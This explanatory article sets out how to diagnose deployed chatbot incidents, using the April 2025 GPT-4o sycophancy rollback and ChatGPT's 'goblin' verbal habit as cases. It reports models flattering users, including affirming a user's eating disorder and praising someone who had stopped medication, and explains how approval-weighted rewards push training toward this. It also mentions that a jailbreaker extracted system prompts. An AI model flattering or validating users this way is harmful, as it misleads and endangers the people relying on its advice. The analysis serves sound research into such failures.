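# Diagnosing AI behavior incidents: written guidance, training, prompts, software faults or users

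## How a chatbot's behavior is produced and where it can go wrong

An AI behavior incident occurs when a chatbot or other deployed AI model gives answers or takes actions that its developer did not intend or that alarm people outside the company. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had a famous one in 2023, and OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude have had others since. The developer often publishes a postmortem explaining what caused the incident and why nobody caught it sooner. In postmortems, companies have blamed their training methods, an edited line of instructions, faulty server software and users who baited the model.

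Diagnosing an incident means working out which explanation is right. This matters mostly because the fix depends on the cause. A company can delete a bad instruction in minutes, while a habit that came from training usually takes more training to remove. The output alone rarely shows the cause, because quite different faults can produce the same words.

In an invented case, Dana wants to put $40,000 of savings into a company that mails boxes of pastries to subscribers. Her spreadsheet shows that each box sells for $20 and costs $26 to bake and ship. She pastes the plan into a chatbot and asks what it thinks. It replies, "This is a strong plan, and you should go for it." But she would lose $6 on every box, so gaining customers would only use up her savings faster.

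Dana is made up, but this kind of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is common enough to measure. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations for its 2026 study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison quotes on his blog. The classifier flagged sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

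### What training does

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer takes a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and tunes them until the program is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue any text, which makes it a poor assistant. Given Dana's plan, it might add another page, or write a gushing or scathing comment like those people leave under such plans online.

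Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses to many prompts, a reward signal scores each response, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

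Training usually uses several reward signals at once. When choosing them, OpenAI considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. For example, suppose the total reward is R = w·F + (1 − w)·A, where F scores how frank and accurate a response is, A scores how much users like it, and w is the weight on frankness. Suppose also that a frank reply to Dana gets F = 0.9 and A = 0.4, and a flattering reply gets F = 0.3 and A = 0.9. With w at 0.7, the frank reply gets the higher reward, 0.75 to 0.48. With w at 0.4, the flattering reply does, 0.66 to 0.60. The switch happens at about w = 0.45. Real reward systems are more complicated than a sum of two terms, but a change in weighting can still reverse which behavior training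 favors, even if no written rule changes.

Training scores a model's responses, but more than one learned habit can produce the same response. A model that earned high scores for criticizing weak essays may have learned something closer to "find fault with prose" than to "be candid", and the narrower habit does not cover Dana's spreadsheet. Developers use the term generalization for how training on some cases carries over to others.

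### What a written rule does

A specification is the developer's written statement, public or internal, of how its model should behave. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. The latest version, introduced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is built around five values. Anthropic's counterpart for Claude is *Claude’s Constitution*. OpenAI writes mainly for human readers and Anthropic mainly for Claude itself, but both documents serve in a diagnosis as a record of what the company wanted.

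Neither one directly sets the model's behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behavior the company wants and is separate from the machinery that produces it. A rule can change what Dana reads only if somebody builds it into the training, the tests a model faces before release, or the text the model receives along with her question.

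Anthropic is the clearest example of the training route. Claude models use the constitution to generate training material for future Claude models. In January 2026, Anthropic said this material included conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. The future models therefore learn from a large set of examples derived from the constitution, and those examples can cover some parts of it thinly and give a skewed picture of others.

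*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested how often OpenAI's models comply with the company's Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 of its clauses. An automated grader, itself an OpenAI model, received the Model Spec, the reply and a short note on what compliance meant in that case. It scored each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025, complied 72% of the time. GPT-5 Thinking complied 89% of the time, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

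These percentages do not estimate how often users encounter violations, because Guo and Wolfe did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests come up. Some of GPT-4o's shortfall comes from measuring an older model against newer policies. Still, the prompts were simple everyday requests with no tricks, and even the best model failed on about one in nine.

OpenAI gives four reasons why a model might depart from the company's written rules. Training may lag behind the rules, which OpenAI usually aims to write zero to three months ahead of its models. Training can also accidentally teach something that conflicts with them. No training process covers every situation that arises in real use. Finally, a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. The lag has continued beyond the early versions of the rules.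 When OpenAI released the October 2026 update, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the changes and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting.

Conversely, a model can behave as a rule prescribes for reasons that have little to do with the rule. OpenAI once advised its models in writing to show their work before answering hard calculations. It reports that its newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning anyway. A match between written guidance and behavior is therefore weak evidence that the guidance caused the behavior.

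### What happens when the user presses Enter

The model's weights are already fixed when Dana types her message. The text the model receives varies from one conversation to the next, and her message is only part of that text.

The system prompt comes before Dana's message. It is a set of instructions that the developer can change in minutes without retraining the model. If Dana is using another firm's app built on the same model, that firm may have added its own instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version in force that April, ranks OpenAI's rules and system messages first, then the app builder's instructions, then the user's, then weak defaults. Users typically see only their own messages and the replies, so Dana can't tell whether the system prompt includes an instruction to use an encouraging tone.

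Products also add text from other sources. A search tool may insert web pages, and a memory feature may insert notes from earlier chats. In the 2025 ranking, web pages and other tool results have no authority, so a model should not obey instructions it finds in them. But training has to teach the model this rule, and inserted text can influence an answer even if it contains no instructions. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a subsection OpenAI added in October 2026 on how conversations and memories should inform the model's picture of what people want. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of the request.

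ChatGPT also cuts down conversations that grow too long for the model to process, favoring the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. If Dana pasted her costs an hour ago, the model may no longer see them.

All this text then goes to the serving system, the hardware and software that run the trained model. For each next token, the model produces a set of probabilities, and the software usually draws from them at random, so the same question can get a frank answer once and a flattering one minutes later, even when nothing is broken. That alone makes a single screenshot weak evidence. The harness is the product software around the serving system, and it manages the model's context, tools and settings. A specification doesn't describe the serving system or the harness. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec covers the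 model and leaves out much of the product around it, including memory, custom instructions and monitoring.

### Six causes

Faults at these stages sort into six causes.

| Cause | Definition |
|---|---|
| Specification gap | The written guidance does not cover the case, covers it ambiguously or contradictorily, or gets it wrong. |
| Training failure | The guidance is adequate, but training taught the model something else. |
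| Prompt edit | Someone changed the system prompt, and the behavior follows from the new wording. |
| Contaminated context | Text from search, memory, a document or earlier in the conversation pushed the answer off course. |
| Serving or harness fault | An error in the hardware, routing or software around the model changed what went in or what came out, while the weights stayed the same. |
| User provocation | The user shaped the conversation so as to draw the output out. |

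OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, lists only three sources of risk: manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers.

A diagnosis naturally starts by checking whether the developer's written rules already covered the behavior. Developers also cite the need for this check as a reason to publish their rules. Amanda Askell of Anthropic told Lawfare that without a published constitution, people who see a model behave badly can't always tell whether its makers wanted that or made a mistake.

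For Dana the answer seems to be yes, at least if her chatbot was ChatGPT in April 2025. In the "Don't be sycophantic" section of that month's Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that when a user asks for a critique of ideas or work, the assistant should give constructive feedback and act as "a firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". In one worked example, a reply breaks this rule by praising a haiku without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables. Praising a business plan that loses money on every sale would break the rule more clearly.

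A yes still needs checking. The relevant text is the version in force when the developer trained the model. Later versions can be misleading, because when OpenAI finds that training has taught something inconsistent with the Model Spec, it may change either the behavior or the document. The public text may also be incomplete. OpenAI says the published Model Spec may leave out details, and Anthropic has supplementary guidelines for particular topics, as well as specialized models that do not fully fit the constitution. Some rules are also only defaults. A user or app builder could explicitly override the sycophancy rule, so if Dana had asked only for cheering, the praise might have been within the rules.

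A specification may also cover a case only partly, for example by requiring warmth in one place and honesty in another without explaining what to do when they conflict. OpenAI tries to resolve this conflict in its specification by asking for politeness without white lies. Where a developer has not resolved it, two careful readers can disagree about whether the praise broke a rule, and their disagreement is a sign of a gap in the guidance.

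### One sentence, six repairs

Suppose first that the company's internal guidance instructs the model to support users' goals and keep an encouraging tone, but doesn't cover plans that will lose money. The trainers followed this guidance, and the flattery Dana received was consistent with it, so the fault is a specification gap. More training on the same guidance would make the flattery more reliable. Someone has to write a better rule and then use it in training and testing.

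Suppose the company instead had a good rule, like OpenAI's, but a reward that gave too much weight to user approval, as in the calculation with w at 0.4. Dana would read the same sentence, but the cause would be a training failure, and improving the rule would not help. The company would need to change the reward signals or the examples and retrain the model. It could go back to an earlier version in the meantime.

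A model might be frank on Monday and less frank on Tuesday because an employee added "affirm the user's ambitions" to the system prompt, hoping to make the product friendlier. The weights are the same on both days, so removing the line should restore Monday's behavior. Customers who use the same model without that system prompt should never have seen a change.

Contaminated context can cause a bad answer even when little or nothing is wrong with the prompt or the training. The product's memory may hold a note from last spring, when Dana was having a hard month and asked for encouragement. Or a search may have returned the sales page of a company that franchises pastry boxes, and the answer echoed it. The remedy is to delete the note, filter the source or train the model to give such material less weight. These categories can overlap. If the developer's rules already required the model to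 discount sales pages, the underlying fault is in the training.

A harness fault could be mistaken for flattery. Suppose the software trimmed the conversation and dropped the spreadsheet, leaving only Dana's lively description of the pastries. Praise would then be a fairly reasonable response to what the model received. A routing error might also have sent her question to a weaker model that can't follow a cost table. Engineers would fix either fault in code. Retraining the model instead would be expensive and leave the bug in place.

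Last, Dana may have spent twenty messages instructing the chatbot to play her most devoted fan, then posted a screenshot of the final reply. Whether anything needs fixing depends on the model's disposition, meaning how readily it flatters across ordinary requests that aren't meant to provoke flattery. If it flatters only when told to, the developer may leave it alone. But if the written rules require the model to resist this kind of pressure and it gives way, training failed even though the user provoked the flattery.

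Several of these can be true at once. A model with a mild lean toward praise might stay frank under the old system prompt but praise too much under the new one. Removing either the lean or the prompt line would have saved Dana from the bad advice, so each can fairly be called a cause. A developer that names only the prompt line is correct, but leaves the lean in the weights, where the next prompt edit may bring it out again.

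### Why the model shipped

None of the six causes explains why the behavior reached the public. That has separate causes, and accounts of incidents often confuse the two. For example, the lack of a test can explain why a developer released a model that flatters users, but not why the model flatters them.

A developer normally has several chances to stop an update before release. OpenAI said in 2025 that it used fixed sets of test questions, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations, and A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new model and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. In Dana's case, the test sets may have contained no bad business plans, which would be a missing test. Or a staff member may have reported the gushing tone and managers launched anyway because the other numbers looked good, which would be a bad launch decision. Adding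 the test or overruling the managers would have kept the model from reaching Dana, but the model would have been just as inclined to flatter. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 covers the cause of the flattery and the failure to stop the release under separate headings, which makes the account easier to check than most.

These checks are better at catching some causes than others. They take place before launch, so they can catch a training failure. But a system prompt edited later may not get the same review, and a serving fault can begin weeks after a model has passed every test. A/B tests are also weak at catching flattery because they rely partly on what users like, and Dana would probably have given her answer a thumbs-up on the day she got it.

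## ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025: a written rule that training overrode

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began flattering people so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI already had a written rule against flattery, and it later explained how its training had probably worked against that rule. It published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, once the withdrawal was complete, and a longer postmortem on May 2.

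The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

By then, users had posted many examples. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes one user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another user, who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and got them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Georgetown Law's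 *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, reports that when a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT responded that it was proud of them.

User provocation can explain a few of the worst examples, but not a change that so many people noticed on the same weekend. Some of the users were baiting the chatbot, and single screenshots are weak evidence, but the user who asked the cafe question didn't ask for praise. OpenAI, which could see far more than screenshots, agreed that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic and said it was also validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

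### The rule in force

The Model Spec then in force dated from April 11, two weeks before the release. In its section on sycophancy, OpenAI instructs the assistant to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", and says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. OpenAI did not add the rule at the last minute. It had announced a major revision of the document on February 12 in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), and the headline of *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, from the tech site The Decoder, mentioned the wish for a less sycophantic ChatGPT.

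The April document rules out white lies, so the model's flattery can't be defended on the grounds that the guidance left conflicts between kindness and honesty unsettled. In the document's example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. Telling him that she surely will if he is truly sorry breaks the rule. The compliant reply is sympathetic but declines to predict what she will do.

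So a missing rule can't explain the praise for the cafe. It is a little less clear whether the emotional responses, such as sympathizing with an angry user, broke the rule, because the sycophancy section mostly concerns opinions, facts and critiques, and it allows the assistant to empathize with why a user holds a view. But OpenAI said its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and did not blame ambiguous wording.

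A lag between writing the rule and training on it also doesn't explain why GPT-4o became more flattering. The model may not yet have been trained on the February revision, but that lag would have left it about as flattering as before.

### The system prompt as a suspect

Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, gave the first explanation from inside the company. He posted that it had launched the update with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since found a fix. If he was right, the flattery came from a prompt edit rather than from training.

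*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) gives the wording before and after Sunday's change. A well-known jailbreaker had extracted both versions from ChatGPT. The change replaced an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The old instruction seems a plausible cause of the flattery, and many people thought it was the cause.

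Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" line was not the cause, and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. If it had, the line alone can't explain why the flattery jumped in late April. It might still have contributed, since newly trained weights could respond more strongly to an old instruction. OpenAI could have tested this by running the new model without the line and the old model with it, but it reports no such comparison in either of its posts.

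The new wording in Sunday's patch partly suppressed the flattery, but this doesn't show that the old prompt caused it. An instruction not to flatter should reduce flattery whether the habit comes from the old prompt or from the weights.

The prompt theory persisted among ordinary users after the correction. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found many users who thought the flattery was a business decision to keep people engaged, including one who cited the leaked prompt as proof. Users named training on human feedback as the main cause in only about 0.05% of the discussions.

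### What OpenAI thinks went wrong in training

OpenAI builds each major update to GPT-4o from many smaller adjustments to the training process. Teams test these separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy once they were combined.

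The change that got the most attention was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the feedback data probably made the shift larger.

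As in Dana's case, a change in weighting alone can reverse which answer wins. In a second toy example, also with invented numbers, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With the primary signal alone, the candid answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If the developer gives the primary signal a weight of 0.6 and approval a weight of 0.4, the totals become:

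- candid: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68
- flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

The flattering answer now gets the higher total score, although the primary signal still ranks the two answers correctly. This happens once approval gets more than a third of the total weight.

Testing each training change separately might miss the problem. With the same numbers, suppose three changes each move 0.15 of the weight from the primary signal to signals that, like approval, favor the flattering answer.

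| Changes included | Weight on primary signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Any one | 0.85 | 0.755 | 0.645 |
| Any two | 0.70 | 0.710 | 0.690 |
| All three | 0.55 | 0.665 | 0.735 |

If a team tests any one of the three changes alone, the candid answer wins comfortably, and it still wins when any two are combined. It loses only when all three are combined, and removing any one of them fixes the problem. Each team could therefore find evidence that its own change was the cause, or that another team's was.

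Public accounts differ in how firmly they attribute the flattery to one part of the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI examined the update's components and "discovered the culprit", which was giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI wrote more cautiously that each change "may have played a part".

An ablation could have distinguished between these possibilities. To cover every combination of the three suspect changes, OpenAI would need to run the same sycophancy test on eight versions of the model. That is expensive, but OpenAI could learn a lot from just a few of them. It published no ablation with either post, and didn't disclose the weights or what the primary signal measured.

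OpenAI's two posts seem to differ on whether the feedback signal was new. In the first, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an ordinary part of training its models, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it described the feedback signal as something the update introduced. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use of the data, which OpenAI had been collecting for a couple of years. The company may have used the data less directly before. Joanne Jang, its head of model behavior, said that it "didn't bake in enough nuance" when incorporating feedback, which fits either a new signal or an old one given too much weight.

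The flattery jumped when the trained model changed, so a training failure is by far the most likely cause. The more specific claim that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was to blame rests mostly on OpenAI's own account and on outside research into what people reward.

### Why approval rewards agreement

Researchers had suspected for years before the incident that training on human approval makes chatbots flatter users. In the standard method, people pick the answer they prefer from each pair, and a developer trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict their choices. The developer then uses that model's scores as the reward when training the chatbot.

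*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, is the best-known early study of sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used for training, and had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

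Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the endorsing answers, because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections came without any explanation. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsing answers, but for the hardest misconceptions, the endorsing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

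Optimizing against such a model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some kinds of sycophancy rose, including a tendency to praise arguments that the user liked. In a separate experiment, the researchers generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. This reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that they measured. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

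Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, later found an exception. They asked an open model called Starling and its version from before reinforcement learning for feedback on 100 poems. Starling was sycophantic, but reinforcement learning had increased this only slightly, and they concluded that its reward model did not encourage the behavior. That reward model had learned from machine-generated data, so the result doesn't rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy in other models. It does show that a model can be sycophantic even if its reward model doesn't encourage sycophancy.

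Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training will increase sycophancy. In the idealized version of reinforcement learning that they study, the trained model gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p(y) × e^(β·r(y)),

where p(y) is the answer's probability before this training, r(y) is its reward, and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. When the push is gentle, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers earn more on average than correcting ones. When the push is strong, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to raise it, even if the average agreeing answer scores worse.

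The toy example shows that a small difference in reward can greatly change how often a model flatters. Suppose the model can only choose between the two answers, gives the flattering one 20% of the time before reinforcement learning, and trains with β = 10. Under the primary signal alone, flattery falls to about 3%. Under the mixed reward, which scores the flattering answer just 0.04 higher, it rises to about 27%. With β = 50, it rises to about 65%. A reward that holds sycophancy in check therefore continually counteracts a tendency the model already has, and weakening that reward lets the tendency return.

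To see how common such rewards are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers also generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest. Generating more replies made the chosen one more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the rest.

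Most reward models in this experiment behaved correctly on most prompts, so approval is a biased but still useful signal. The theory also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, which no company has. But the observed effect went in the predicted direction, which is good evidence for the mechanism.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters may prefer an answer because it agrees with their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. People who click thumbs-up in ChatGPT are judging replies to their own misconceptions, unlike the crowd-workers in Sharma's study, who judged replies to someone else's. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, but if it holds, the thumbs data would be close to the worst kind of human feedback for this bias.

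Experiments with users measure more directly what people like. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. About two-thirds imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. The other 800 talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. People rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. But these replies also left them more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair the relationship.

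The comparison was between taking the user's side and disapproving, with no neutral reply, so it can't show whether people enjoy flattery or just dislike criticism. Naveed and Fain (2026) come closer to separating the two in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, a mild flatterer and a strong flatterer. In one study, 200 people debated policy topics with a persona. In a second, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

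When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accurate persona was right 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the strong flatterer. But people found the accurate persona less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The two flatterers got no significantly better ratings than the ordinary model, though with about 50 people per persona in each study, a modest benefit from extra flattery could have gone unnoticed. Still, the results suggest that people penalize candor more reliably than they reward extra flattery. That would better explain a model that gradually criticizes less than one that tells people they are geniuses.

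### Flattery before the update

The thumbs signal also cannot fully explain the flattery, because ChatGPT was already flattering people in March. That month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. After the April release, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these updates included the March version, known internally as GG, which OpenAI later restored.

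So the rollback removed the increase in flattery but left a fair amount in place. A reward signal introduced in April can explain the increase but not the flattery that remained. This fits the finding by Sharma and colleagues that sycophancy exists before reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's description of a primary reward signal that had been restraining it. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

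OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory feature increased the sycophancy, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In those cases, contaminated context would have added to a fault already in the model's weights.

### The decision to launch

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, including those of behavior, generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

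The only warning came from some expert testers, who reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favorable numbers and launched the model. It later wrote that this was "the wrong call" and that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other measures.

Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues at the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate updates down to a handful for A/B testing. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, later called HH, and were more likely to return daily when using it, according to four employees. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users too lavishly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI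 gave the metrics more weight than these concerns and went ahead with HH.

The Times's account is hard to reconcile with the most natural reading of OpenAI's postmortem, which says that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion wasn't part of the formal testing, and OpenAI did acknowledge earlier discussions of the risk. But the postmortem suggests that staff were only vaguely uneasy, while the Times reports that some had named the problem before launch.

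HH's success in the A/B tests suggests that users didn't mind the flattery, but not that they preferred HH because of it. HH differed from the other versions in other ways, and users may have liked those differences.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly who approved the release or what the threshold was. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed both among its open questions and noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries and had not arranged independent verification.

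Lawsuits have offered a rival diagnosis. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), lawyers for Allan Brooks, who says that ChatGPT pulled him into a mental health crisis, allege that OpenAI made the product sycophantic through deliberate design choices and that the harm "was not a glitch". OpenAI's reported attention to daily return rates gives this some support, since a company that selects for return visits may also select for flattery. But OpenAI could have chosen a metric that favors flattery without wanting flattery, and it withdrew HH within days of seeing the results.

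A later filing, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. That allegation concerns GPT-4o's original launch in 2024, not HH, so it can't show who overruled whom in April 2025. Both complaints are one side's allegations, not findings by a court.

### Whether an untested rule counts as a rule

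Calling this a "training failure" may understate the specification's role. OpenAI had a written rule that its models shouldn't flatter people, but no release test that checked whether they did. A rule that nobody enforces is arguably a defect in how the company writes specifications, whatever the rule says. OpenAI partly conceded this in its postmortem, where it wrote that stating its goals was not enough and that they "need to be backed by strong evals".

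OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues released theirs publicly in 2023. A sycophancy score would have changed the argument inside OpenAI by giving numbers to the side that had only a feeling. Writing a test also forces people to decide borderline cases. The Model Spec is clear that the assistant should mention a haiku's missing syllables, but less clear about how warmly it should praise a mediocre poem that follows all the rules.

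Most of this is persuasive as a criticism of OpenAI's process but less so as a diagnosis, because the missing test helps explain why HH reached the public but doesn't explain why it flattered people.

The objection would be stronger if OpenAI had never built the sycophancy rule into its training. OpenAI takes the Model Spec into account when choosing reward signals, and the primary signal evidently discouraged flattery to some extent. But OpenAI has not said whether any signal scored answers against the sycophancy rule itself, or whether the primary signal discouraged flattery only as a by-product of rewarding accuracy and helpfulness.

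## ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–2026: a verbal habit traced to one reward

From late 2025, ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in answers that had nothing to do with fantasy. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal it had used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives more evidence than the company's posts about flattery, including a comparison of the model with and without the suspect prompt.

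### From complaints to a suspect

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines these as recurring expressions only weakly tied to what the conversation needs. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

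The habit was more noticeable in GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a post on the forum Hacker News, the user pants2 described a chat that mentioned goblins three times in four messages, including in the phrase "hiding exclusions like little goblins". One commenter guessed that such metaphors are a compact way to describe messy systems. Another suspected that the goblins came from a watermark that OpenAI had made too strong.

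OpenAI looked again, and this time it found that the mentions clustered among users who had selected the Nerdy personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the relative rates:

- Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7
- everything else: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342

Goblins appeared about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in the rest. OpenAI points out that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. But we can't use the figure to separate the effect of the Nerdy prompt from that of the Nerdy training, and some of the gap could come from users, since people who pick a nerdy chatbot may talk about fantasy games more often.

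### The prompt and the reward

The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. The parts OpenAI published don't mention creatures. OpenAI thinks the prompt partly explains the quirkiness, but it also suspected the training because mentions of goblins had become more common from one release to the next.

To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had generated for the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

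That percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that could produce it is 21, with higher scores in 16. If the reward were neutral and the datasets independent, a share at least that high would occur by chance in about one of every 75 audits of that size. This is decent evidence, but it would be weaker if OpenAI checked dozens of reward signals and reported the one that stood out.

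The reward could explain goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but they also appeared without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training in samples with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

The rise in samples without the prompt is the best evidence that the prompt alone was not the cause, because that rise must have come from changes in the weights. It is also compatible with the large gap between Nerdy and everything else. Suppose 10,000 Nerdy answers contain 78 goblins and 10,000 ordinary answers contain one. If training triples both numbers, to 234 and 3, Nerdy still has 78 times as many, but ordinary users see three times as many goblins as before.

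### How a reward for one thing teaches another

OpenAI says it rewarded creature metaphors unknowingly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how this can happen with an equation that biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that can be read off the answer itself, such as whether it contains "goblin", one training step changes the trait's average level T by

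ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

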